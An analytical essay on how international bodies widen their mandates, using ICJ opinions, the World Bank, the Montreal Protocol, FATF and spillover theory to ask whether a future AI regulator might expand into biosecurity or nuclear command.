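# Mandate creep and scope expansion in a future international AI regulator

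## What an international mandate is and how it can widen

Could an international authority with power to set, check or enforce rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) later expand into biosecurity or nuclear command? Biosecurity means measures to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. Nuclear command means the people, procedures and systems by which a state decides on, orders and controls the use of nuclear weapons. No such AI authority exists as of December 2026, but states have a long record of setting up international bodies for one subject, and some of those bodies later worked on other subjects while others did not. Understanding that record requires a few distinctions, mostly about who agreed to what.

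A mandate consists of the tasks and powers that member states have given a body, in its founding treaty or in later decisions. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, intergovernmental organisations must report regularly on their mandates to an organ where the member states sit, and whoever gives a mandate keeps some control over how the body carries it out. The UN Secretary-General's *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) goes further, calling mandates the "property and responsibility" of the governments that adopt them and giving the UN system only the job of implementing them. This is a fair statement of the official doctrine, but it leaves out much of what happens in practice.

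### The parts of a treaty body

International organisations are set up in much the same way. Governments negotiate a treaty, which gives the new body goals, organs to pursue them, and a legal personality separate from that of its members. *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes* (Arsanjani, 2019), a report for the Institute of International Law, defines an international organisation by these features. All the members typically sit in an assembly, and many bodies add a smaller council or board that meets more often. A secretariat, made up of permanent staff under a director-general or secretary-general, does the work between meetings.

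The division between governments and staff is less clear than this suggests. *Who and What Is IOM For?* (Bradley, Costello and Sherwood, 2023) explains that at the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the Council of member states determines and reviews policy, while the Director General runs operations and also drafts proposals for the Council to act on. So the people who would do any new work can also draft the proposals on whether to take it on.

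How a body is funded can also affect whether its mandate widens. *What Is the UN General Assembly?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that each state has one vote in the assembly, which approves the UN's budget. IOM has a very small core budget and relies almost entirely on funds that donors give for particular projects. *Crisis and change at IOM* points out that this gives it a financial reason to broaden its work. Fixed dues create less of that pressure, but they leave a body vulnerable if a large contributor stops paying.

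Voting rules determine how many governments it takes to block a change. Consensus lets any one government block it, while under majority voting a government can be outvoted and still be bound by the result. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank weight votes by financial stake. A single body can also use different rules for different kinds of decision, which is why Hooghe et al. (2017), in their method for measuring the authority of international organisations, score six areas separately: policy making, constitutional reform, the budget, the treatment of members that fail to pay, the admission of members and their suspension. A body may decide routine policy by simple majority while its treaty is almost impossible to change. The UN is an extreme case, since an amendment to its Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including every permanent member of the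 Security Council.

### Scope and authority

Scope is the range of subjects a body works on. Authority over a subject is what the body may do within it, from publishing advice to inspecting sites and binding its members. The two vary independently, though people often conflate them when they call an organisation "powerful".

Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 international organizations, as of 2010, on two kinds of authority. Governments delegate authority when they give it to an independent body, usually the secretariat, and pool it when they give up their vetoes and accept joint decisions that bind them. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) scores zero on both. All its decisions need consensus, its common projects are not binding, its conventions bind only the states that ratify them, and its secretariat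 has no formal role in setting the agenda. Seven governments founded SAARC in 1985 to cooperate in several technical fields, and added trade liberalisation in 2006.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) deals with shipping, initially its safety and later also pollution from ships. Its members decide by simple majority on conventions and regulations, on the budget, and on suspending states that do not pay, which puts it in the top tenth of the sample for pooling. The IMO is therefore narrow but strong, though only in the sense that its member governments have power over each other, since its staff of about 300 mostly services committees. SAARC covers more subjects, though still a moderate number, and has no such authority over any of them. The UN General Assembly is a better example of a broad but weak body. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as making recommendations on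 many international issues and managing the UN's own appointments and budget.

How much power an AI authority would gain by "taking on" biosecurity depends on what it does there. Publishing a study of how AI models might help someone design a pathogen would add biosecurity to its scope but give it almost no power over the subject. Sending inspectors into virology laboratories would add the same subject and give it a great deal of power, so a government could welcome the study and still refuse the inspectors.

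Across their sample, Hooghe and Marks also found that the broader a body's range of subjects, the more its members delegate to staff and the less willing they are to give up their vetoes. Their explanation is that a wide portfolio affects domestic politics in more ways, so each government sees more ways to lose a vote that hurts it at home. They compared bodies at a single date, so the pattern does not show what happens when one body widens. Hooghe, Marks, Lenz and colleagues (2023) publish data for that question in *International authority*, which scores 76 organisations year by year from 1950 on and measures authority and policy range separately. Still, the pattern gives some reason to doubt that an AI authority could add subjects and keep majority voting over all of them.

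A body's room to grow also depends on how its founders wrote the treaty. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) separates general-purpose bodies from task-specific ones. Members of a general-purpose body, such as the European Union, share some sense of community and sign an open-ended contract. In a task-specific body, states with little in common agree on a narrow problem and spell out the terms. An AI authority with both the United States and China as members would presumably be task-specific, and its members would have joined partly because the terms were narrow.

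### Four routes to a wider scope

The most visible way to widen an international body's mandate is to change its treaty or write a new one. In 1946 the members of the International Labour Organization (ILO) made the Declaration of Philadelphia part of its constitution, extending its work from conditions of employment to employment policy, social security, housing and child welfare. States can also leave the founding treaty alone and confer powers through a separate one, which the lawyer Dan Sarooshi treats as a distinct process. The convention of the World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, allows it to take on administering other agreements that promote the protection of intellectual property. States' consent is clearest when they change or add a treaty, but this is also the slowest route. Arsanjani calls amendment "cumbersome" for multilateral treaties in general and for founding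 treaties in particular.

A decision by the governing body is quicker. Sixteen states set up IOM's forerunner in 1951 to transport migrants out of Europe, with a mandate due to expire within a year. Over the following decades its Council kept the organization going, let it work in new regions and added new activities without amending the constitution. Some founders write a power to widen the mandate into the treaty itself. Article 352 of the EU's treaty lets governments adopt measures for which the treaties provide no specific power, if the measures serve one of the treaties' objectives. The safeguards are heavy, though, because each measure needs a proposal from the European Commission, the consent of the European Parliament and a unanimous vote of the member governments.

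Reinterpretation changes what people take a mandate to cover without changing its words. The World Bank's founding articles date from 1944, when its first job was postwar reconstruction. The Bank brought governance, corruption and environmental damage into its lending conditions through successive reinterpretations of those articles. Its Executive Directors, who represent the member governments, can interpret the articles formally, by a decision, or informally, in the course of ordinary business. Courts occasionally consider such interpretations, but Arsanjani concludes that there is almost no outside control over them, and that in practice "the limits are to be found in the world political process".

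The remaining way a mandate can widen is through staff's daily work, such as commissioning studies or convening meetings. According to Littoz-Monnet (2017), the secretariat of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, moved into bioethics standards this way, although it had no relevant expertise and other organisations had a better claim to the subject.

These routes often overlap, and an organisation's work can expand before its legal mandate does. By the late 1970s emigration from Europe had dwindled, and IOM's forerunner was sustaining itself through humanitarian operations, some of them well outside its European remit. In 1976 its leaders took a legal experts' report to the Council and asked for a constitution that would cover this work. The members refused and publicly rebuked the Director General for starting the review without consulting them. The leadership tried again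 in the 1980s, and a new constitution came into force in 1989. People inside the organisation saw it as bringing the text into line with what they were already doing.

Bradley and colleagues explain that the rules of an international organisation include its treaty, the decisions its organs take under that treaty, and its established practice. So if staff do something for long enough and governments do not stop it, that practice can become evidence of what the organisation may do.

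### Authorised expansion, mandate creep and the charge of "mission creep"

Authorised expansion is a widening of scope that member states have agreed to by treaty, protocol or formal decision, including a vote of a governing organ. Mandate creep is a widening through interpretation or daily staff practice, without a fresh decision by member states. Reinterpretation can be either. If the World Bank's directors adopt a reading by formal decision, governments have agreed to it. If the same reading enters gradually through legal advice and loan documents, it is creep, even if every government is content with the result. Creep can later become authorised expansion, as IOM's did in 1989. "Mandate creep" here describes how the scope widened and implies no fault.

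Telling them apart can be hard, because old decisions pile up and staff can usually find one to cite. Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reported that more than 85 per cent of UN mandates contain no provision for review or termination, and that several UN entities cite the same mandates to justify separate programmes and budgets. Global Issues' *UN80* (2026) reported that the General Assembly has since adopted a resolution meant to improve how mandates are created, implemented and reviewed.

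Scholars use "mission creep" in roughly the procedural sense. Sinclair, in *To Reform the World*, applies it to organisations that expanded their powers without formally amending their treaties. Politicians use the phrase differently, to criticise an organisation's priorities. On 23 April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that mission creep had knocked the IMF and the World Bank off course (Botros, 2025, *Scott Bessent says the World Bank and IMF need a total overhaul*). Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) quotes his view that the IMF was spending "disproportionate time and resources" on climate change, gender and social issues. Central Banking's *US Treasury secretary accuses IMF and World Bank of ‘mission creep’* reports that he also alleged "expansive policy overreach".

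The accusation of mission creep has some basis for the World Bank, since environmental work entered through interpretation rather than amendment. But the bodies that made those interpretations consist of governments' representatives, including the American one. Schonhardt (2025), in *Bessent accuses World Bank and IMF of climate 'mission creep'*, reported that the same speech pressed the Bank to put investment in fossil fuels first, which is a complaint more about the direction of the Bank's energy work than about whether it should do any. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2025 wrap up* (2025), from a group that campaigns on both institutions, objected that climate change does severe economic damage in vulnerable countries. On that view, climate change falls within the core mandate and there has been no mission creep. The two sides disagree about what counts as economics, and counting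 votes or amendments can't resolve that disagreement.

To prove an accusation of mandate creep, someone would have to show that the subject lay outside the existing mandate and that no decision of the members had added it. Few people who make the accusation do this. Mandate questions can also be ignored. Martha observes in *Mandate Issues in the Activities of the International Fund for Agricultural Development* that they sometimes impose real constraints on a body, but that people disregard them in some political circumstances.

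### Stagnation and overreach

International bodies do not normally widen their scope. A body stagnates when its scope stays fixed although connected problems have grown. In *Discovering cooperation*, Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022) try to explain why some organisations accumulate delegated authority over time while in others it stands still or declines. They trace the difference to how open-ended the founding contract was. Their explanation covers authority rather than scope, and a body could grow in one while stagnating in the other.

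Overreach is a use of power that members refuse to accept when the body needs their cooperation. Overreach and creep can each occur without the other. Ervin Hexner, a former IMF lawyer whom Arsanjani quotes, wrote in 1964 that the Fund's board had reinterpreted its treaty far beyond the founders' intentions, and that member states had expressly or tacitly approved. UNESCO overreached without creep in 2011, when its General Conference, the assembly of its member states, voted to admit Palestine as a full member. The General Conference had the authority to make this formal decision, which concerned membership and not scope. The United States responded by cutting off all its funding.

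## When a body may lawfully take on new subjects

UNESCO's members clearly had the legal power to admit Palestine, but it is often harder to say whether a body may take up a new subject. Founders write treaties in general terms and can't foresee every task, so lawyers must work out what a treaty allows beyond its express words. They rely mainly on two doctrines. Under the doctrine of implied powers, a body has the powers it needs to carry out the tasks in its treaty, even if the treaty doesn't mention those powers. The speciality principle limits an international body, unlike a state, to the powers its purposes call for. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has set out both doctrines in advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from UN bodies but are not binding.

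### Implied powers

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN could bring a claim against a government responsible for an injury to a UN agent, both for the UN's own losses and on behalf of the victim. The UN Charter does not mention such claims.

In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN could claim for both its own losses and those of its injured agents, although the Charter did not expressly say so. The UN had to be able to claim for its own losses because its members had given it functions that it could not carry out if every claim needed the joint action of fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. Claiming for the victim was harder to justify, because the victim's own country traditionally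 does that. The Court reasoned that the UN has to send agents to dangerous places and that they must be able to count on its protection. An agent who depended on his own government would lose the independence that the Charter requires. The Court concluded that the Charter gave the UN the power to claim for victims by necessary implication, as "essential to the performance of its duties".

In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, Hackworth (1949) found no implied power to act for the victim. His test, quoted in *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations*, was that implied powers come only from express ones and reach only as far as those require. The majority instead asked what a body needs to do its job. That test is more generous because treaties usually describe the job more broadly than the powers. But even the majority gave the UN only a new way to protect its own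 agents, which was already part of its work. Nothing in the majority opinion suggests that a body can use implied powers to take on a different subject.

In 1962 the International Court of Justice considered a bigger extension. The UN had sent peacekeeping forces to the Middle East in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, although its Charter does not mention peacekeeping. Some governments, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay for them. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which all members have to share. Objectors argued that only the Security Council could act on peace and security, so the Assembly could not charge members for these operations.

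In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to five that the costs of the UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo were expenses of the UN. The Court read the Security Council's responsibility for peace as primary but not exclusive. The Charter reserves coercion to the Council, but neither force was there to coerce a state. The Court also put the burden of proof on objectors by presuming that any action appropriate to one of the UN's stated purposes is within its powers. The UN has no procedure for reviewing such actions. The Charter's drafters had rejected proposals in 1945 to make the Court its final interpreter, so the judges concluded that each organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction.

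This presumption covers a great deal for the UN, because the purposes in its Charter range from peace to economic, social, cultural and humanitarian goals. It would cover much less for a body with one narrow purpose. Winning the legal argument did not settle the dispute over money. *The Changing United Nations Constitutionalism* describes how Western governments followed the opinion by trying to take away the Soviet and French votes in the Assembly. They dropped the attempt in 1965 without getting the money.

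### The World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons

The hardest test of these doctrines involved the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. In the 1980s expert groups working for the WHO studied how a nuclear war would affect health and health services. They concluded that treatment would be hopeless and prevention was the only sensible approach. In 1993 Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico proposed that the WHO ask the ICJ whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution.

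*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) recounts the debate in the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states sit. Vanuatu's delegate spoke of leukaemia, miscarriages and contaminated food after nuclear activity in the Pacific. The British delegate called the proposal pointless, expensive and disruptive. The American delegate objected that it would draw the WHO into arms control debates that belonged to other parts of the UN, and France and Russia made similar complaints.

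The WHO's legal counsel then told the delegates that the health effects of nuclear weapons fell squarely within the WHO's mandate, and that the Assembly could also consider whether using the weapons would violate the WHO's constitution. But he said that whether their use was lawful in general was not normally the WHO's concern, so the WHO could not normally refer that question to the Court. The delegates voted by secret ballot, 73 to 40, to refer the question anyway.

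The Court replied on 8 July 1996, in the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). A specialised agency, which is a treaty body linked to the UN and responsible for one field, can get an advisory opinion only on three conditions:

1. The General Assembly has authorised the agency to request opinions.
2. The question is a legal one.
3. The question arises within the scope of the agency's activities.

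Nobody disputed the authorisation, which the WHO had held since 1948. The Court also accepted that the question was legal. It held that neither the question's political aspects nor any political motives of the governments behind it affected its jurisdiction.

The Court rejected the request because it saw no sufficient connection between the organization's functions and the question the WHO had asked. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions. These allow it to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity, and to take measures to protect people if someone uses the weapons. But none of the functions concerns whether a hazardous activity is legal. The health effects, and the measures the WHO had to take, would be the same whether or not the use was lawful.

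The WHO's supporters argued that the law was within its remit because only prevention works, and prevention requires clarity about the law. The Court replied that the WHO may take only preventive steps that fall within its functions. It also noted that the WHO's own experts had said in a 1987 report that it was not for them to outline the political steps that would remove the threat.

The Court accepted that international bodies can have implied powers, but held that a power to address the legality of nuclear weapons was not a necessary implication of the WHO's constitution, given the purposes its members had assigned to it. Finding such a power would disregard the speciality principle. The Court also relied on the design of the UN system, in which the UN has general powers and each specialised agency has a sector. The WHO's sector is public health, while the use of force, the regulation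 of armaments and disarmament belong to the UN itself. The judges wrote that it would be hard to see what "specialized" meant if an agency needed only to show that a weapon could affect its objectives.

The remaining arguments for jurisdiction concerned what the members had done. Practice can help to establish what a treaty means, but the WHO's earlier reports and resolutions had dealt with the effects of nuclear weapons and never with their legality, and one contested resolution could not amount to a practice. The Court also refused to treat the 73 votes as proof of competence, because a majority can follow every rule of procedure and still exceed the body's powers. The General Assembly had passed a resolution welcoming the WHO's request, but the Court treated that only as political support. It declined to answer the request by eleven votes to three. According to Weeramantry, it had never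 before declined to answer a request from an authorised UN organ or agency.

Each of the three dissenters attacked a different part of the reasoning. Weeramantry argued that the majority had misdescribed the question. In his reading, the WHO had asked only about states' obligations to each other concerning health, the environment and the WHO's own constitution, rather than about legality in general, and had left out the mere threat to use the weapons, which has no medical consequences. He also worried that other agencies would now hesitate to bring their legal doubts to the Court. Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, objected that the majority had decided the substance while claiming to deal with a preliminary point, since its ground for refusing to answer the question was closer to an answer than to a reason for refusing. Koroma (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion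 of Judge Koroma*, stressed that the WHO deals primarily with preventive medicine, and thought that placing a catastrophe of this size outside its activities "borders on the unreal".

The majority's argument is weakest on the WHO's constitution. A body would seem entitled to ask what its own founding treaty requires of its members, and the WHO's counsel had told the delegates that this part of the matter was theirs to consider. The Court replied that the WHO may not seek an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. On the wider point the majority has the stronger argument, if only because the dissenters' approach has no obvious limit. War also damages farming, aviation and shipping, and the agency for each could make the same claim as the WHO.

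Akande (1998), in *The Competence of International Organizations and the Advisory Jurisdiction*, reads implied powers more broadly, so that a body may do anything that is directed at its purposes and would make it more effective. The WHO's request would be much easier to defend under that test.

The General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice a broader version of the question, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the Court answered it the same day in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The Charter allows the Assembly to ask about "any legal question", so the scope condition did not apply. The Court voted thirteen to one to reply, with Judge Oda against. It held that using the weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but could not decide whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence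 in which a state's survival was at stake. The speciality principle had determined which body could ask, but it did not spare the nuclear powers an opinion on the subject.

If governments founded an AI authority as a UN specialised agency, all of this reasoning would apply to it, including the passage that leaves the regulation of armaments to the UN itself. If they founded it by a separate treaty outside the UN system, the speciality principle would still apply, but they could loosen that limit by writing wider purposes into the treaty.

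### How the World Bank reached governance

The World Bank's lawyers faced a more explicit obstacle than the WHO's did. The Bank's founding articles forbid it to interfere in a member's political affairs or to let a member's political character influence its decisions, which must rest only on economic considerations. Yet the Bank now works on courts, corruption and the rule of law.

The Bank's lawyers at first took a permissive view of its powers. Aron Broches, an early General Counsel whom Arsanjani quotes, thought the Bank could use a power if doing so might further its purposes and its articles did not prohibit it, even if the power was not reasonably implicit in an express one. This test is far looser than the ICJ's in 1949, which required the power to be essential.

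The World Bank's charter prohibits it from engaging in political activity. In a 1990 legal memorandum, Ibrahim Shihata, then its General Counsel, argued that some features of government have direct economic effects. He reasoned that a country that cannot account for public money or enforce its laws predictably will waste loans and discourage investment, so the Bank could help with civil service reform, legal reform and financial accountability. It still could not tell a borrower what form of government to have. The ban stayed in force, but the Bank could now treat much of what people would ordinarily call politics as economics. A later General Counsel, Roberto Dañino, used a similar argument to conclude that the Bank could take human rights into account.

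Van den Meerssche (2017), in *The evolving mandate of the world bank*, calls the World Bank's move into governance "competence creep", but finds that the Bank's founding articles shaped the result. Shihata had to balance the Bank's purposes against its prohibitions, and he arrived at an idea of the rule of law that was peculiar to the Bank and based on statistical regressions rather than established legal doctrine. So the prohibitions did not keep the Bank out of governance, but they affected which parts of governance it worked on and how its staff had to justify the work.

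### How much the law restrains

No court ever reviewed Shihata's memorandum, and probably none could have, because the articles of both the Bank and the IMF send disputes about interpretation to the institution's own organs. In their 1952 case before the ICJ about Morocco, France and the United States read some of the IMF's articles differently, but both accepted that only the IMF could interpret them authoritatively, and the Court did not address the point.

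Only UN organs and agencies that the General Assembly has authorised can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. Governments that are outvoted on widening a body's work therefore cannot ask the court whether the change is lawful, and the majority has little reason to. The WHO case is an unusual exception, because the judges examined the WHO's mandate only to decide whether they had jurisdiction. If the World Health Assembly had instead adopted a resolution declaring nuclear weapons unlawful, the question of its competence would probably never have reached the court.

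With courts largely absent, Arsanjani finds that the remaining control lies with the members, since a body can't function without their cooperation and a reading that too many of them reject would eventually break it. An interpretation becomes authoritative if the members generally accept it, even if some disagree. Sarooshi (2003), in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, makes a related complaint that bodies have increasingly interpreted their own powers, including powers to bind, in ways that blur the role of state consent.

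The law still has some effect. Legal advice gives reluctant governments an argument, as it did in the WHO debate, even if they then lose the vote. Martha found that mandate questions had highly varied effects on the work of the UN's agricultural development fund, and could create demands for action as well as limit it. Arsanjani observes that bodies have been cautious with provisions that specifically limit their competence, and much freer with general ones. This suggests that governments that want to keep a body out of a subject should explicitly exclude that subject instead of relying on a narrow statement of purpose, though the Bank's experience suggests that even this may have limited effect.

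### The Montreal Protocol and the step from ozone to climate

Governments that want a body to take on new subjects can avoid these arguments by agreeing to the expansion. One way is to confer the power through a separate treaty. Sarooshi gives the example of Italy's African colonies after the Second World War. The peace treaty left their future to Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union, with the decision passing to the UN General Assembly if the four could not agree within a year. They could not, and the Assembly accepted the task and passed resolutions on Libya, Eritrea and Somalia. Sarooshi adds that such a treaty is not enough by itself, because the body must also be competent to exercise the power.

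The original treaty can also include rules for adding new subjects, as some proposals for AI bodies do. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can change their obligations by adjustment or by amendment.

An adjustment changes the limits or the timetable for a chemical that the Protocol already controls. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting, provided that the two-thirds includes two separate majorities:

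- a majority of the parties present and voting that operate under Article 5 of the Protocol, which are developing countries with later deadlines
- a majority of the other parties present and voting

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it. Unless the parties decide otherwise, it takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them. The original 1987 rule required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which allowed the big consumers to block adjustments together. The parties replaced that rule in 1990, when they were trying to bring in more developing countries. In practice they have made their adjustments by consensus, so the voting rule has mattered mainly as a deterrent to holding out.

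Adding a new chemical requires an amendment. The parties can adopt one by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, but it binds only the states that ratify it. Governments thus let a majority tighten the controls on chemicals the Protocol already covers, for example by phasing them out faster, but each state kept the right to decide whether to accept controls on a new one.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 is the clearest case of the Protocol taking on a new subject. Manufacturers had replaced the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the Protocol should control HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made their own proposal. India, China and several Gulf states resisted for years. They argued,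 among other things, that HFCs were outside the Protocol's mandate because they were a climate problem and an existing climate treaty already covered them. Supporters replied that the Protocol had created the market for HFCs by driving out the alternatives, and that it had the right experts, industry contacts and funding to deal with them.

The objectors agreed in return for later deadlines and promised funding. Under the amendment, countries must cut their HFC use by 80 to 85 per cent in stages, the richer ones by 2036 and the last group of developing countries by 2047. The text also states that HFCs remain within the scope of the climate treaties, which addressed the fear that one regime was taking the subject from another. China and India joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

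The parties had begun to address climate change before 2016. When they brought forward the phase-out of an earlier group of substitutes in 2007, they encouraged one another to choose replacements that did less damage to the climate. This was easy to agree on because it only affected how they did their existing job. Binding limits on a gas that does not deplete the ozone layer took seven years of negotiation, and each state had to ratify them. The speciality principle was never a serious obstacle, since states were changing the treaty themselves, but the new subject was also very close to the old one because the same industries made the chemicals and the same national officials already regulated them.

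### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has widened its scope further, and it has no founding treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, set it up at their Paris summit in 1989 to fight money laundering. It writes recommendations, sends teams to assess how well countries follow them, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The recommendations are not legally binding, but banks treat listed countries as risky, so a listing can make foreign payments slower and more expensive.

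For its first thirty years the FATF worked on fixed terms, which ministers had to renew. Its subjects grew as follows:

| Year | New subject | How governments added it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Terrorist finance | G7 finance ministers called for a special meeting after the September 11 attacks, and the members adopted new recommendations there |
| 2012 | Finance for weapons of mass destruction | The members revised the recommendations, and ministers renewed the mandate until 2020 |
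| 2018–19 | Virtual assets such as Bitcoin | G20 finance ministers asked for action, and the members extended an existing recommendation |

In April 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended. None of these steps needed a treaty or a vote in a national parliament, although many parliaments later had to change their laws to comply. The new recommendations on terrorist finance came less than two months after the attacks. The Kigali Amendment took seven years to agree and then had to be ratified.

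This was mostly authorised expansion, since the members took a formal decision each time. The addition of virtual assets is closer to creep, because the members extended an existing rule to a new kind of business and could present the change as keeping the old subject up to date. The speciality principle hardly applies to any of these changes, because a court applying it asks what powers states conferred by treaty, and here they conferred none.

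Critics object that the consent came from too few governments. The FATF has about forty members, but some two hundred jurisdictions have committed to its standards, often because they fear being listed. Most of those jurisdictions had no vote when the FATF took on new subjects. Charities object more specifically to its work on terrorist finance. The FATF's early guidance described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and some governments used that guidance to justify restrictions on groups they disliked. Banks also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that seemed too much trouble to check.

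Defenders reply that the FATF did not invent the new subjects. In 1999 governments had adopted a UN treaty that requires its parties to make terrorist financing a crime. The treaty took effect only in April 2002, but in September 2001, a month before the FATF acted, the Security Council ordered all states to do the same. Non-members also take part through regional bodies, which carry out many of the assessments. The FATF stopped describing charities as "particularly vulnerable" in 2016, and in 2023 it revised the recommendation again to discourage blanket restrictions. These answers are reasonable for terrorist financing, where nearly every state had some separate obligation. They are weaker for virtual assets, where no treaty supported the new standard, and the correction on charities came fifteen years after the rule. The FATF could add subjects quickly partly because it did not need the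 agreement of the governments that bore much of the burden.

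## Why solving one problem can draw a body into the next

The parties to the Montreal Protocol began regulating HFCs largely because their success in phasing out earlier chemicals had created the market for HFCs. Political scientists call it spillover when work on one problem creates pressure to act on a connected one. They developed the idea in the 1950s while studying European integration, and at first thought the process was more or less automatic. That proved wrong, and later theorists have mostly tried to specify when spillover happens and when it doesn't.

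### From Mitrany to Haas

The Second World War prompted many writers to draft plans for a new world order (Rosenboim 2013, *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*). One of them was the economist David Mitrany, who published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. He wanted separate international agencies for practical jobs such as running railways or shipping, rather than a world government. The job would determine each agency's form and membership. He expected that as experts solved problems across borders, the people who benefited would gradually transfer their loyalty to the agencies. This approach became known as functionalism.

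Mitrany expected new agencies to form more than he expected existing ones to broaden their mandates. A functionalist worried about engineered pathogens would probably set up a biosecurity agency rather than give the subject to an AI authority.

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, described a different process in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), his study of the European Coal and Steel Community. Six countries had run a common market in coal and steel through the Community since the early 1950s. Haas argued that governments cannot integrate one sector without also integrating related ones. A common market in coal and steel works badly if each country still sets its own transport rules, because the raw materials have to move between countries. Haas therefore expected one set of European institutions to take on more sectors over time. He even predicted a European political community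 within the twelve-year transition period that the six had set for their next project, the European Economic Community (EEC). Leon Lindberg, who studied the EEC's first years, was more cautious. He thought politicians and officials would shift their expectations to the new institutions, but not necessarily their loyalties, and he did not specify an end point.

*Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter 2009), a survey of this school, distinguishes three kinds of pressure that Haas and Lindberg described. Other scholars labeled them later.

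Functional spillover happens because problems are connected. Governments find that they can achieve their original goal only by acting on something else as well, as when integrating their coal and steel markets required them to act on transport.

Political spillover comes from people outside the body's own staff. Haas focused on parties, trade unions and business associations, which he expected to lobby the new institutions once they saw benefits there. Lindberg focused on the thousands of national civil servants who met regularly in European committees. He thought the habit of working together would make them more inclined to look for joint solutions.

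In cultivated spillover, the body's staff broker deals between governments and promote links between issues that would give the body more to do. Haas thought the European Commission could get governments to trade concessions in related fields so that each gained something.

### Four premises

Put together, the argument for spillover has four premises:

1. The problem that governments gave to the body is connected to problems that they did not.
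2. The partial solution fails, and people can see that the gap is the reason.
3. Groups with a stake in the result take their demands to the international body instead of to their own governments.
4. Governments would rather widen the body's scope than let it fail.

Europe's border controls illustrate the argument well. In the 1980s the members of the European Community set out to complete a single market, including free movement of people. Governments were unlikely to stop checking passports at their internal borders without proper checks at the external ones, which required a common visa policy. They also feared that a person refused asylum in one country would apply in the next. Niemann and Schmitter count this as strong functional pressure because governments cared a great deal about the original goal and could not easily reach it without the additional measures.

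Even here, the Community did not widen its remit straight away. Five governments signed the Schengen agreement on border checks in 1985 as a separate treaty, and the European Union absorbed it only in 1999, with Britain and Ireland staying out. The connection between the problems explains why governments had to act on visas and asylum, but not why they should have acted through the existing body.

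The fourth premise is the weakest. Lindberg wrote that spillover could not be expected if the member states lacked the will to proceed. This condition is sensible, but it weakens the theory considerably, because the pressure was supposed to help explain why governments become willing. Niemann and Schmitter concede that the early versions never properly specified the conditions for spillover, and they add the condition that decision-makers must find the functional pressure compelling. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, defends Haas against critics who treat the theory as static. Haas and his colleagues did keep revising it, but each revision made spillover less certain.

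Western Europe was also an unusually favourable place to look for spillover. In *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, Schmitter (2002) lists conditions that the early writers took for granted and that he and others noticed only when they studied other regions. All the member states were democracies, their citizens could organise freely across borders, the benefits were spread around, and another organisation handled the region's military security.

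### The other outcomes

Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, studied two Latin American trade schemes in the 1960s and saw little spillover in either. In *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration*, first published in 1970, he treated integration as a series of crises. In each crisis, governments reconsider both the body's scope and its authority, and they can increase or reduce either one, so there are several possible outcomes besides spillover. The table combines Schmitter's later account with a summary of the original list in Stumpf's *The further development of Neofunctionalism*.

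| Outcome | Scope | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Greater |
| Spill-around | Wider, often through new specialised bodies | About the same |
| Build-up | The same | Greater |
| Retrench | Narrower | Greater |
| Muddle-about | Members carry on through the crisis without changing the institutions | No deliberate change |
| Spill-back | Members withdraw from commitments, so scope, authority or both shrink | |
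| Encapsulation | Settles at its existing range, with marginal changes at most | Settles |

Schmitter considered the normal result to be encapsulation, in which states create a body to deal with a common problem, it does so tolerably well, and they then try to seal it off from its surroundings. He pointed to the hundreds or thousands of international arrangements that provide a service and never become anything more.

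Schmitter hypothesized that spillover requires members to be moderately dissatisfied with a body. Members that think they are getting a fair return have no reason to reopen the terms, so a successful body tends to stay where it is. Moderately dissatisfied members push the body into new areas or give it more resources, but beyond a certain point they start cutting it back or leaving. Schmitter admitted that the hypothesis would be hard to test on its own, with so few cases and so much changing at once.

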